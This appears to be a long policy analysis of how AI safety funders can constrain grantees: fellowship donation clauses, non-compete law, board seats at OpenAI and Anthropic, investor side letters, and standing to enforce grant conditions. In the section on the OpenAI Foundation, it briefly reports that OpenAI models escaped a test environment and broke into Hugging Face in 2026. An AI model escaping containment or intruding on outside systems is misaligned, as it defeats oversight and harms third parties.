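The clause specifies when a job must start for the donations to be due, but not when the donations end. A fellow who joins one of the companies six months after the fellowship and stays for five years at $400,000 a year would owe $200,000 a year, as much as the whole stipend for a five-year doctorate.

| If the donations end | Months of donations | Total |
|---|---|---|
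| Two years after the fellowship | 18 | $300,000 |
| Two years after the job starts | 24 | $400,000 |
| When the fellow leaves the company | 60 | $1,000,000 |

The last reading fits the words best, because the fellow agrees to donate "each month" and nothing sets a limit. But a fellow could reasonably have thought that a two-year clause meant two years of donations. Courts often resolve such ambiguity against whoever wrote the contract, which here would favour the fellow.

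The regulation test became harder to apply in September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national AI safety rules. OpenAI can now argue it no longer meets the definition. The institute can reply that the clause names OpenAI, or that the rules OpenAI wants are too weak. A company may also support national rules partly because they would replace stricter state laws. Anthropic publicly backed a binding California law on AI transparency in September 2025, two months before applications closed, and the institute still named Anthropic. This suggests that supporting one binding law is not enough to fall outside the definition.

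A fellow also needs to know when the test applies. If it applies on the day the fellow accepts the fellowship, OpenAI's later change of position makes no difference. If it applies when the fellow starts the job, a student can't know five years ahead which employers will count. If it applies every month, the duty to donate could stop when a company endorses a bill and start again when its lobbyists try to weaken it. The simplest fix would be for the institute to publish a list of companies each year and hold fellows to the list in force when they accept a job.

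The words "completing my Buterin Fellowship" leave another gap. Doctoral students in machine learning sometimes drop out to take a company's job offer, and many spend summers as interns at companies. Read literally, the clause covers neither group, because neither has completed the fellowship. The institute may have meant to include dropouts, who are arguably the clearest case of the loss it wants to prevent.

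Stock options make the clause hard to apply. Employees of private companies often can't sell or transfer their shares for years, and the value may change greatly in that time. The clause doesn't specify whether the fellow should donate half of the options when the company grants them, half of the shares when the fellow owns them, or half of the money from a sale. If the company grows fast, half of the sale money could be many times what half of the options were worth when granted. The clause also doesn't specify what happens if the fellow and the institute can't agree on a charity, and it doesn't require the fellow to report a new job or show anyone a payslip.

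In many cases, the clause probably doesn't cover founding a company. If Tamay Besiroglu had accepted this condition when he left Epoch AI, his later move to Google DeepMind would have fallen within the two years, but Mechanize, which he co-founded, might not have counted as a company racing to build AGI.

### How strongly the donation affects a decision

Suppose a fellow can earn $400,000 a year at a frontier AI company or $150,000 at a nonprofit. If the fellow joins the company, the clause requires donating half the salary, which leaves $200,000 before tax. This cuts the company's pay advantage from $250,000 to $50,000 and removes most of the financial reason to choose it, but a fellow who would rather work there can still afford to.

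A company can't easily offset the fellow's loss by raising their pay, because half of any extra pay also goes to charity. It would have to pay $800,000 for the fellow to keep $400,000. It could cover a fixed debt to the funder much more easily, with one signing bonus.

The fellow might also work at the nonprofit until the two years are over, which costs $500,000 in lost pay. Joining the company immediately costs $200,000 a year in donations. If the donations continue for as long as the job does, waiting is cheaper for anyone who plans to stay more than two and a half years. If they end after two years, they total $400,000, and joining at once is cheaper. Whether the clause encourages people to spend two years elsewhere therefore depends on when the donations end, which the clause does not specify. These sums ignore tax and changes in the value of shares.

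The clause costs fellows least if they already planned to give away much of their income. Someone who would have donated half of a high salary to malaria prevention could still do so under the clause, provided that the institute accepts the charity. The clause therefore gives such fellows less reason to avoid capabilities work.

### How many trainees join frontier AI companies?

The share of trainees who go on to work at frontier AI companies depends greatly on the training programme. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its staff supervise safety research, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. By the company's count, over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Companies run such programmes partly to recruit, so this figure is probably well above the rate for independent programmes. Anthropic's figure leaves out fellows who joined other frontier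 AI companies.

MATS, an independent programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, published a survey of its alumni in 2024. Of 157 people from its early rounds, 72 replied. Nearly four in five were working on AI alignment, either in a job or independently, and only one (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. People who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to answer, and the survey is now old. It classified people by the work they did rather than by employer, so some of those in alignment jobs were presumably at frontier AI companies.

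The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that far more trainees join these companies to work on safety than to work on capabilities. The Buterin clause would treat both groups alike. In a hypothetical case where 20 fellows joined a frontier AI company and three of them worked on capabilities, all 20 would owe donations, including the 17 in safety jobs. The institute intends this because it objects to both kinds of move. A funder that objects only to capabilities work would, under the same clause, require donations from 17 people whose jobs it doesn't object to in order to deter the other three.

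Such a funder could limit the condition to capabilities roles, but that limit would be hard to enforce. Employees change teams, and someone who works on making a model follow instructions more reliably may count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. A condition based on the employer is crude, but anyone can check it from a public profile.

The institute could easily collect better figures. Its pages list 15 doctoral and four postdoctoral Buterin fellows. A yearly count of how many work in universities, nonprofits, government, company safety teams and company capabilities teams would show whether the clause addresses a common problem. With only 19 fellows, though, each person who moved would change a category's share by about five percentage points.

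### Non-compete law

A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a competitor after leaving a job. California, where most of the named companies have their headquarters, is unusually strict about these agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids every contract that restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints on employees.

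In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court held that section 16600 invalidates a financial penalty for joining a competitor as well as an outright ban, unless the employer needs it to protect trade secrets. The company had stopped a retired employee's pension, under a rule in its retirement plan, because he went to work for a competitor. A duty to give up half of one's pay looks a lot like such a penalty.

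In 2025, California passed AB 692, a law on "stay-or-pay" contracts, which make workers pay if they leave a job, for example by charging them for their training. For contracts signed from January 2026, the law generally forbids terms that require a worker to repay an employer or training provider, or that impose a penalty, when the work relationship ends. Its definition of a worker includes people in job training programmes. Exceptions include government loan forgiveness programmes and some signing bonuses.

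There is no general federal ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule against most of them in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The FTC still pursues individual companies whose agreements it considers unfair. Its authority over genuine nonprofits is limited, so the rule might not have applied to a charitable funder.

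State laws therefore matter most, and they differ widely. Delaware's supreme court ruled in 2024 that a partnership could withhold money promised to former partners who competed with it, without having to show that the restriction was reasonable. Massachusetts limits most non-competes to a year, requires employers to offer something in return, and bars them from enforcing non-competes against student interns. Two fellows who made identical promises could have different rights because one studied in California and the other in Massachusetts.

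UK courts enforce a restraint of trade only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Legitimate interests include trade secrets and customer relationships, but not a wish to have fewer competitors. As in California, a financial penalty can count as a restraint. In *Bull v Pitney-Bowes*, an English case from the 1960s, the judge struck down a pension rule that took away retired employees' benefits if they joined a competitor.

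Employers in the UK can still use reasonable non-competes, and AI companies do. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year while continuing to pay them. In November 2025, the UK government published a working paper with options for reform, including limiting how long non-competes can last and banning them completely.

### Do these rules apply to a fellowship pledge?

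They don't clearly apply, and a lawyer could make a serious argument on either side.

A fellow in California would first argue that section 16600 protects "anyone" and does not mention employment. The fellow promises to give up half their income for working in a lawful profession, and under *Muggill*, a penalty can be a restraint. A court might also consider that the promise binds young researchers who need the money, and that it may last indefinitely.

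The institute would reply that it neither employs the fellow nor competes with OpenAI. It gives money for research and asks for something in return, but it collects nothing itself, and students who dislike the terms can look for another grant. It could also cite *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), in which the California Supreme Court said that courts should judge restraints in contracts between businesses by whether they are reasonable, not treat them as automatically void. A fellowship is not a contract between businesses either, so a court would have to decide which line of cases fits better.

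AB 692 seems less likely to apply, because it is mainly about the cost of leaving, whereas the Buterin donation depends on where the fellow goes next. A fellow who completed the fellowship could join a university and owe nothing, or join Meta and owe half of their pay. Requiring fellows to repay their stipend if they left the programme early would be closer to what the law forbids.

In the UK, the institute could be at a disadvantage because it has no commercial interest to protect, such as trade secrets or customers. It would have to persuade a court that preventing conflicts of interest among safety researchers is a new kind of legitimate interest. The English rule against penalties might help a fellow less than it first appears, because it applies to sums due for breaking a contract. Joining Anthropic would trigger the fellow's duty to donate without breaking the contract.

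Because the law is unsettled, the clause may work mainly as a moral commitment. A fellow who signed it knowingly may feel bound by it, and colleagues may think less of someone who ignores it. It is also unclear who could sue to enforce the clause when the money is owed to a charity that nobody has chosen yet.

### Service obligations

Governments often take the opposite approach. They specify the work a trainee must do and demand repayment if the trainee doesn't do it.

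The NIH uses a mild version for postdoctoral researchers on its National Research Service Awards. They take on a month of obligation for each month of support in the first year. They can meet it through health-related research or teaching, or by staying on the award for a second year. Those who do neither must repay the money with interest, less a share for any months served. Work in a company can qualify, so the scheme keeps people in a field without steering them away from particular employers. Doctoral students have had no such obligation since 1993.

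An AI safety funder that copied the NIH's service requirement would probably have little effect on acceleration, since safety work at OpenAI would count as service. The funder would need a narrower definition of service, such as research at a university, nonprofit or government body.

The NSF's CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service is closer to that model. It pays for up to three years of study in cybersecurity, and graduates must then work for the government, mostly in federal agencies, for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan. The government historically reported that more than 90% of graduates found qualifying jobs. That rate is impressive because companies in the field pay far more, although people who apply for such a scholarship presumably like the idea of public service.

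The scheme also depends on suitable jobs being available. When the federal government froze much of its hiring in 2025, many CyberCorps graduates could not find qualifying work and faced large debts. AI safety nonprofits have few vacancies and uncertain budgets, so a service obligation in the field would need a generous exemption for people who looked for such work and didn't find it.

Compliance in other programmes has varied widely. The US government's TEACH Grants support students who promise to teach for four years in schools that serve poor families. A 2018 study for the Department of Education examined recipients who had received grants before mid-2014 and found that 63% of them had had their grants turned into loans. Some had changed careers, but others were teaching in suitable schools and had failed to send in the right form on time. The department later restored many of the grants.

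The timing of the promise seems to matter a great deal. In a 2004 article, Donald Pathman and colleagues compared state programmes that paid American doctors to work in places with too few of them. Where students had accepted scholarships in return for later service, about two thirds completed it. In programmes that mostly dealt with doctors who had finished or nearly finished their training, for instance by repaying their student loans while they served, 93% did. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the likely explanation is that a first-year student has to guess what life will be like in seven years, while a trained doctor is choosing a specific job in a specific town.

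Doctoral fellows in AI safety are in the same position as the medical students, but their field changes much faster. This is a good reason to pay some of the money after the doctorate. A funder could offer each fellow $50,000 a year for the first two years of independent safety work after graduating, instead of penalising those who join a company. This would halve the gap between a $150,000 safety job and a $250,000 company job, though it would do much less against a $400,000 salary. It would also avoid most of the legal difficulty, because the funder would be paying for work it wants rather than recovering money from former fellows.

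If the funder preferred repayment, it could at least limit the debt. Under a rule that cancels one fifth of the debt on a $200,000 stipend for each year of service, a fellow who left for a company after two years would owe $120,000. Unlike a Buterin fellow, they would know in advance the most they could owe, but a frontier AI company could easily pay the debt to hire them. A private foundation would also need legal advice in California, since AB 692's exception for loan forgiveness covers only government programmes.

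### Pledges and notice

A voluntary pledge costs the funder almost nothing. Fellows might state in writing that they don't intend to work on capabilities for two years, or that they would turn down shares if they joined a frontier AI company. People often fail to carry out their intentions, so many would probably break such a pledge if they got a large offer. A public pledge might work better than a private one because breaking it would be embarrassing. But it would also be awkward for people who had honestly changed their minds, and might discourage them from saying so.

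A notice period is less restrictive and may achieve nearly as much. For two years after the grant, the fellow must tell the funder 30 days before accepting a job at a frontier AI company or founding an AI company. The funder can use those weeks to ask about the role, introduce the fellow to other employers or offer another grant. It can't stop the move, so a court is much less likely to see the duty as a restraint on the fellow's career. But AI companies sometimes want an answer within days, and a fellow might lose an offer by waiting. A period of one or two weeks would reduce that problem and still leave time for a conversation.

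Notice would also give the funder a record of where its fellows went and why. If most of them said they couldn't find a well-paid job outside the companies, the funder would know to pay for more such jobs. If they said only the companies had models worth studying, it could negotiate access for outside researchers. A donation clause with no duty to report would not provide this information.

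## Does a board seat give a funder control over a grantee?

A board seat gives a funder a vote and early knowledge of an organisation's plans. It gives control only if the funder can win the vote and the staff accept the result. Some decisions that speed up AI never come to a vote. For example, even a funder with a majority on Epoch AI's board could not have stopped staff from leaving to start Mechanize.

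### What each right allows

Some governance rights let a funder block a decision, while others only let it learn about the decision. OpenAI's current structure includes examples of most of these rights. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this corporation. Most of the examples in the table come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lists the Foundation's rights.

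| Right | What the holder learns | What the holder can block | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Whatever the board receives | Nothing alone, unless the vote is close | Open Philanthropy's director at OpenAI from 2017 |
| Observer seat | Usually the same papers and discussions | Nothing | The chair of the Foundation's safety committee attends the company's board meetings |
| Information right | Whatever the agreement lists | Nothing | The same chair receives what the company's board is told about safety and security |
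| Veto | Plans that need the holder's consent | Only the listed decisions | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets |
| Special shares | Depends on the terms | Often nothing directly, but the holder may be able to replace directors | The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Mission in the charter | Nothing | Nothing directly, but directors can cite it when they refuse | On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission |

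Unlike a grantmaker, a director owes loyalty under US law to the organisation and its purpose, whoever nominated them. A funder's employee on a grantee's board can't simply vote as the funder wishes, and may have to keep what they hear confidential. A right to receive information directly gives the funder less formal power than a board seat, but the funder can freely use what it learns to decide on the next payment.

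### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-known attempt to influence an AI developer from inside is Open Philanthropy's (2017) grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. The grant provided $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

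OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this broader proposal. Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI was working mostly on advancing the state of the art. It thought the money itself would probably do some good, but expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

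Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to be close to an organisation that might become very important. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. A funder with good contacts there could react to events nobody could predict in 2017. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety research would gain legitimacy and that safety researchers would have better careers. In its published case for the grant, it did not mention a veto or a limit on capabilities work, or discuss whether $30 million might help OpenAI build more capable systems sooner.

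Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two still agreed about risk. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its answers.

It did disclose several personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

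The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat that year because of the resulting conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board a few months later but did not represent it. Open Philanthropy had not announced any right to name a successor, so its formal influence ended when Karnofsky left.

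### What did the seat achieve?

In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said faster AI development was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he disputed that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents, and that another company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also said much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

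Someone who later discussed the grant with Karnofsky described his role as speaking up for safety and governance and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. They also said it is difficult to tell what any one director has changed. Directors exert much of their influence in conversations before a vote, which leave no public record. OpenAI already employed people who cared about safety, including Amodei and Christiano, so it might have adopted the same policies without Karnofsky.

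Karnofsky had little formal power to insist on anything. When OpenAI (2018) announced that Elon Musk was leaving the board, the remaining directors were Karnofsky and three of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Under ordinary majority voting, the founders could outvote him whenever they agreed. In the same announcement, OpenAI welcomed Jaan Tallinn, now the chief donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as a new donor but mentioned no board role for him.

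Supporters of the grant have sometimes credited it with results that came years later. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years, and one commentator said this showed the grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that computing power for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 311-fold in four years, so 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the amount in 2027. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that led this work. The promise is weak evidence of Karnofsky's influence in any case, because he had left the board two years before it was made.

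People also disagree about how much the grant sped up OpenAI's research. One critic proposed a deliberately extreme model in which each $1 million pays for one experiment, and each experiment has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, the grant would have paid for 30 experiments and given it a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford 100 experiments, the grant would have raised that chance from 63% to 73%. If it could have drawn on all of the $1 billion that its backers had pledged, the grant would have made almost no difference.

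One defender of the grant thought it had most likely delayed OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm, which came in 2019, because OpenAI would have run short of money sooner without it. Another supporter thought the money mattered much less than the people. They guessed that OpenAI staff who shared the safety funders' general outlook had sped up AI by between six months and three years, although the grant had not caused most of them to work there. If the grant caused even a small part of that speedup, its effect on recruitment could easily outweigh anything OpenAI bought with the $30 million.

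### Did Open Philanthropy pay with its endorsement?

Hoffman (2017) had raised this problem within weeks of the announcement, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He was responding to people who thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else in return for the seat, most obviously the support of a respected safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he worried that future donors would take it as a sign that the whole field approved of OpenAI.

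Readers replied that OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of applicants, so it hardly needed the approval. They also pointed out that a pledge is not the same as money received, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. They seem to have been right about the money, since OpenAI later put total donations to its nonprofit at about $130.5 million. That makes Open Philanthropy's share about 23%, far more than 3%.

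Hoffman replied that if the grant did help OpenAI grow, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous. Any funder that wants a say in a capabilities company faces the same dilemma. The more the company needs the money, the more the funder can ask for, but the more capabilities work the funder also pays for.

The criticism is less convincing about Open Philanthropy's motives. Open Philanthropy openly hoped that working with a leading developer would give safety research more legitimacy, so it expected to gain standing from OpenAI as well as lend it some. Hoffman also couldn't show that anyone had joined or funded OpenAI because of the grant. But his warning was reasonable given what people knew in 2017, and Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by publishing its disagreements with OpenAI as they arose.

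### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than Karnofsky ever had, but it failed when it tried to use that power in November 2023. The board legally controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit arm in which Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

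The decision was reversed within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was ready to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was now in doubt. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, said he regretted his part and signed the employees' letter. Altman came back, and only one of the four stayed on the board.

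The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman. A law firm that investigated the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the directors also needed employees to keep working for whoever they put in charge, and they had prepared no public explanation that might have persuaded employees to do so. They were also poorly informed. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

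The board could have stood firm and let most of the staff leave. That would probably have destroyed OpenAI as a company without slowing AI development much, because Microsoft had the computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, and the board couldn't stop the people who had built it from accepting Microsoft's job offer.

The crisis is much weaker evidence about funders. No director represented Open Philanthropy, which had long since paid out its grant. The directors also said they fired Altman for a lack of candour, so they weren't openly trying to enforce a limit on capabilities. Microsoft had more influence that week than any other financial backer, though it had no board seat. OpenAI depended on it for computing power and future money, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave them an alternative to staying.

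A funder that pays most of a small safety nonprofit's costs is in some ways closer to Microsoft's position than to Karnofsky's. It can influence the director without a board vote, because the director knows it can decline to renew the grant. But if the nonprofit's researchers have skills that frontier AI companies want, they can leave as easily as OpenAI's staff could.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

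After the 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation kept considerable power over the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms before they let the reorganisation go ahead.

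The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the clearest evidence so far that a safety body can affect a frontier AI company's decisions. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models were involved and how long the delays lasted.

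Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the reorganisation, reports this testimony but doubts that the Foundation supervises the company closely enough. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that any staff help them oversee the company. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. The committee's power to halt a release can't prevent an accident during testing if its members learn about the danger only afterwards.

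The two boards also overlap heavily. In 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described them as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Someone who sits on both boards has to supervise decisions they helped make. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

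The OpenAI Foundation later addressed part of this problem by naming Paul Christiano to its own board and safety committee, though it made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He can probably judge technical claims that other directors would have to take on trust, but he also has a government post and can't replace a full-time staff.

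The Foundation also has a financial conflict. Not For Private Gain puts its stake in the company at nearly $200 billion. The Foundation can do more charitable work if the company grows, so slowing the company down may leave less money for its other programmes. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security is meant to limit this conflict.

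None of these powers directly limits acceleration. The committee can hold back a model it considers dangerous, but a much more capable model with good safeguards could pass its review. A funder that objects to faster progress itself would need a different right, which OpenAI would have little reason to grant.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Under the original plan, the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

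The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors.

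The founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each of the seven founders who remains gets one vote on how to use it. The share also gives them the decisive say in electing the other three directors. Strategic business partners mostly receive shares without general voting rights, so a company can invest billions of dollars in Anthropic and have less formal say than the trustees, who have invested nothing.

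The trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it acts only by choosing and removing directors. If it wanted a new chief executive, it would need four directors who agreed, and it could replace those who didn't. The new chief executive would then face the problem that OpenAI's board faced in 2023, and would also face founders who still controlled the general shareholder vote.

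Anthropic's founders may also be able to override the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that they can do so together with the employees, who have special shares for voting on certain matters. He expects the trust to gain real control only after enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

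The people chosen give some support to this last view. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These two have experience of regulation and government, but neither is known for technical work on AI safety. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who supervises it.

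The trustees won't lose money if Anthropic slows down, which is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation. But they also have no money to withhold. Outsiders can't yet tell how the trust would fare in a serious disagreement with the company, because none has become public.

Open Philanthropy also had a link to Anthropic's board through Luke Muehlhauser, a senior staff member who was a director until 2024. Open Philanthropy had not given Anthropic a grant, although Moskovitz was an early investor. The link ended when Muehlhauser stepped down to concentrate on his other work, much as Karnofsky's had at OpenAI.

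### What investors in a safety start-up can ask for

A funder that buys shares in a start-up can negotiate rights that grantees seldom offer. Start-ups that sell safety tools rarely publish their agreements with investors, but many American start-ups adapt the model contracts of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. These contracts typically let certain investors see the company's accounts and block its sale, harmful changes to its charter, or the creation of shares that rank above their own. Some investors also get a board seat or send an observer to board meetings.

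These terms protect the investors' money. An investor can use them to block a sale at a low price, but not to stop a safety company from building training environments for AI developers. They may not even cover the most likely kind of takeover. A veto over only a sale of the company might not have covered a licensing and hiring deal like Google's with Mechanize. Most of the rights also end when a company goes public, by which point it has become large enough to matter.

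Some companies write a purpose into their charters by becoming public benefit corporations. One is Goodfire, which makes tools for understanding how AI models work and has Anthropic as an investor. Under Delaware law, such a company must report to shareholders at least every two years on its progress toward its purpose. The purpose gives directors some protection if they turn down a profitable project, but doesn't require them to do so. A purpose such as "making AI safe and useful" would also permit a great deal of capabilities work. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholders has been able to give up the status, unless the charter requires a larger one.

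A side letter, a separate contract between a company and one investor, can be much more specific. The Gates Foundation has used such letters when buying shares in drug companies. In 2019, it invested $55 million in the German company BioNTech, which agreed to work on HIV and tuberculosis and to make the resulting products affordable in poor countries. If BioNTech broke its promises, the foundation could require it to buy back the shares or find another buyer.

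An AI safety funder could use a similar letter to forbid the sale of training data to frontier AI companies. But a right to sell the shares back would often be a weak penalty. Suppose a funder invests $5 million. A start-up with $1 million left when it changes direction couldn't repay that, while one worth $500 million, as Mechanize was in April 2026, could repay it easily and carry on. A veto would be more useful, though later investors may not want to buy into a company if a charity can reject its customers.

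Coefficient Giving faces another problem because the Against Malaria Foundation, which is to receive its start-up shares, has no expertise in AI and would gain financially if the shares rose in value. Coefficient would therefore have to put any veto in a separate contract and keep that contract itself.

### What makes a right hold

A funder's rights give it more influence while the organisation needs its money. Open Philanthropy's grant was a large part of OpenAI's income in 2017. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the size of the grant, and OpenAI could have managed without Karnofsky's goodwill. A funder is therefore likely to lose influence over a successful company quickly, and to keep more influence over a small nonprofit with few other donors. But Open Philanthropy has said that it often hesitates to provide too much of one organisation's budget, and a grantee that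 depends on a single funder may be afraid to disagree with that funder.

The right also has to last longer than the grant. If it belongs to a named employee, it can end when that person changes jobs or marries, so the funder can ask for the right to name a replacement. Many US states also let a nonprofit have a "member", which can be another organisation, with the power to appoint directors or approve changes to the charter. This power resembles that of the OpenAI Foundation's special shares and doesn't depend on further payments. Few funders will want that much responsibility for a grantee. Private foundations also have a tax reason to avoid it, because grants to organisations they control generally don't count towards the 5% of their assets that they must spend each year.

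Finally, the agreement should name a decision that can't go ahead without the funder's consent. Karnofsky had only a broad duty of oversight, while Kolter's committee can delay the release of a model, and has done so. The decision might be whether a research institute gives a frontier AI company exclusive use of a benchmark, or whether a start-up licenses its technology to such a company. Both require a signed contract, so the funder can check whether the grantee asked for its consent first.

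## Who can enforce a grant condition?

If a grantee signs such a contract without asking, the funder may want a court to intervene. In the United States, the right to sue over a charitable gift usually belongs to a state's attorney general, not to the donor. A funder can often keep a right to sue, but it has to provide for that in the grant agreement.

### Three ways to attach a condition

The form of a grant determines who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Under a contract, the funder and the grantee exchange promises, and either can sue if the other breaks one. Under a conditional gift, the grantee owns the money, but if a stated event occurs, it goes back to the funder or to someone else the funder has named. Under a charitable trust, the grantee must use the money for a charitable purpose and owes that duty to the public.

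The table applies each form to a grant for a new AI benchmark.

| Form | What the agreement might provide | Who can sue | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The grantee promises not to give any frontier AI company exclusive access | The funder | Award compensation or order the grantee to keep its promise |
| Conditional gift | If the grantee gives such access, it forfeits the money to a named second nonprofit | The funder, and probably the second nonprofit | Enforce the forfeiture |
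| Charitable trust | The grantee holds the money only for research that benefits the public | The attorney general and, in some states, the donor | Order the grantee to use the money properly or restore what it misspent |

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), the California Court of Appeal explained that courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust, because forfeiture is harsh and does little to carry out the donor's wishes. The word "condition" alone doesn't determine how a court will treat the gift, so a donor who wants forfeiture should state expressly that the recipient will lose the money. The forms can also overlap, as in that case, where the court described the agreement as a contract subject to a condition.

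A contract gives the funder the clearest right to sue, but the funder may not gain much by suing, because courts normally award compensation for financial loss. If a grantee promises not to sell training data to frontier AI companies and sells it anyway, the funder has lost no money, however much harm it thinks the sale did. The agreement should therefore specify a remedy, such as the return of all unspent funds.

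The Buterin fellows' promise to donate half their pay has a similar weakness, even if the law on non-competes allows it. The Future of Life Institute could probably sue for breach of contract, since the fellow made the promise to the institute. But the donation would have gone to a charity, so the institute would have to ask the court to order the fellow to make it. The charity might also have a claim, but only if the fellow and the institute had already agreed on that charity.

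### Why donors usually can't sue

Once a gift is complete, the donor no longer owns the money and the public is supposed to benefit from it, so the attorney general enforces the gift's terms on the public's behalf. UC Merced, for example, states in its endowment guidelines that California's attorney general enforces the terms of gifts the university accepts. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general also protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors.

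Attorneys general, however, have many other duties and small budgets for enforcing the terms of gifts. According to *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California law, this work can't realistically be a priority for them. They may also never hear about a breach. Research that makes AI more capable can also be a proper charitable activity, so if a nonprofit received money for "AI research in the public interest" and its work mostly helped developers, an attorney general would have little to object to.

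Even a professional funder can lack standing to enforce its grant conditions. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation promised the University of Bridgeport up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation complained that its money had gone into general funds. In 1997, Connecticut's supreme court held that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved a right to enforce the grant's terms.

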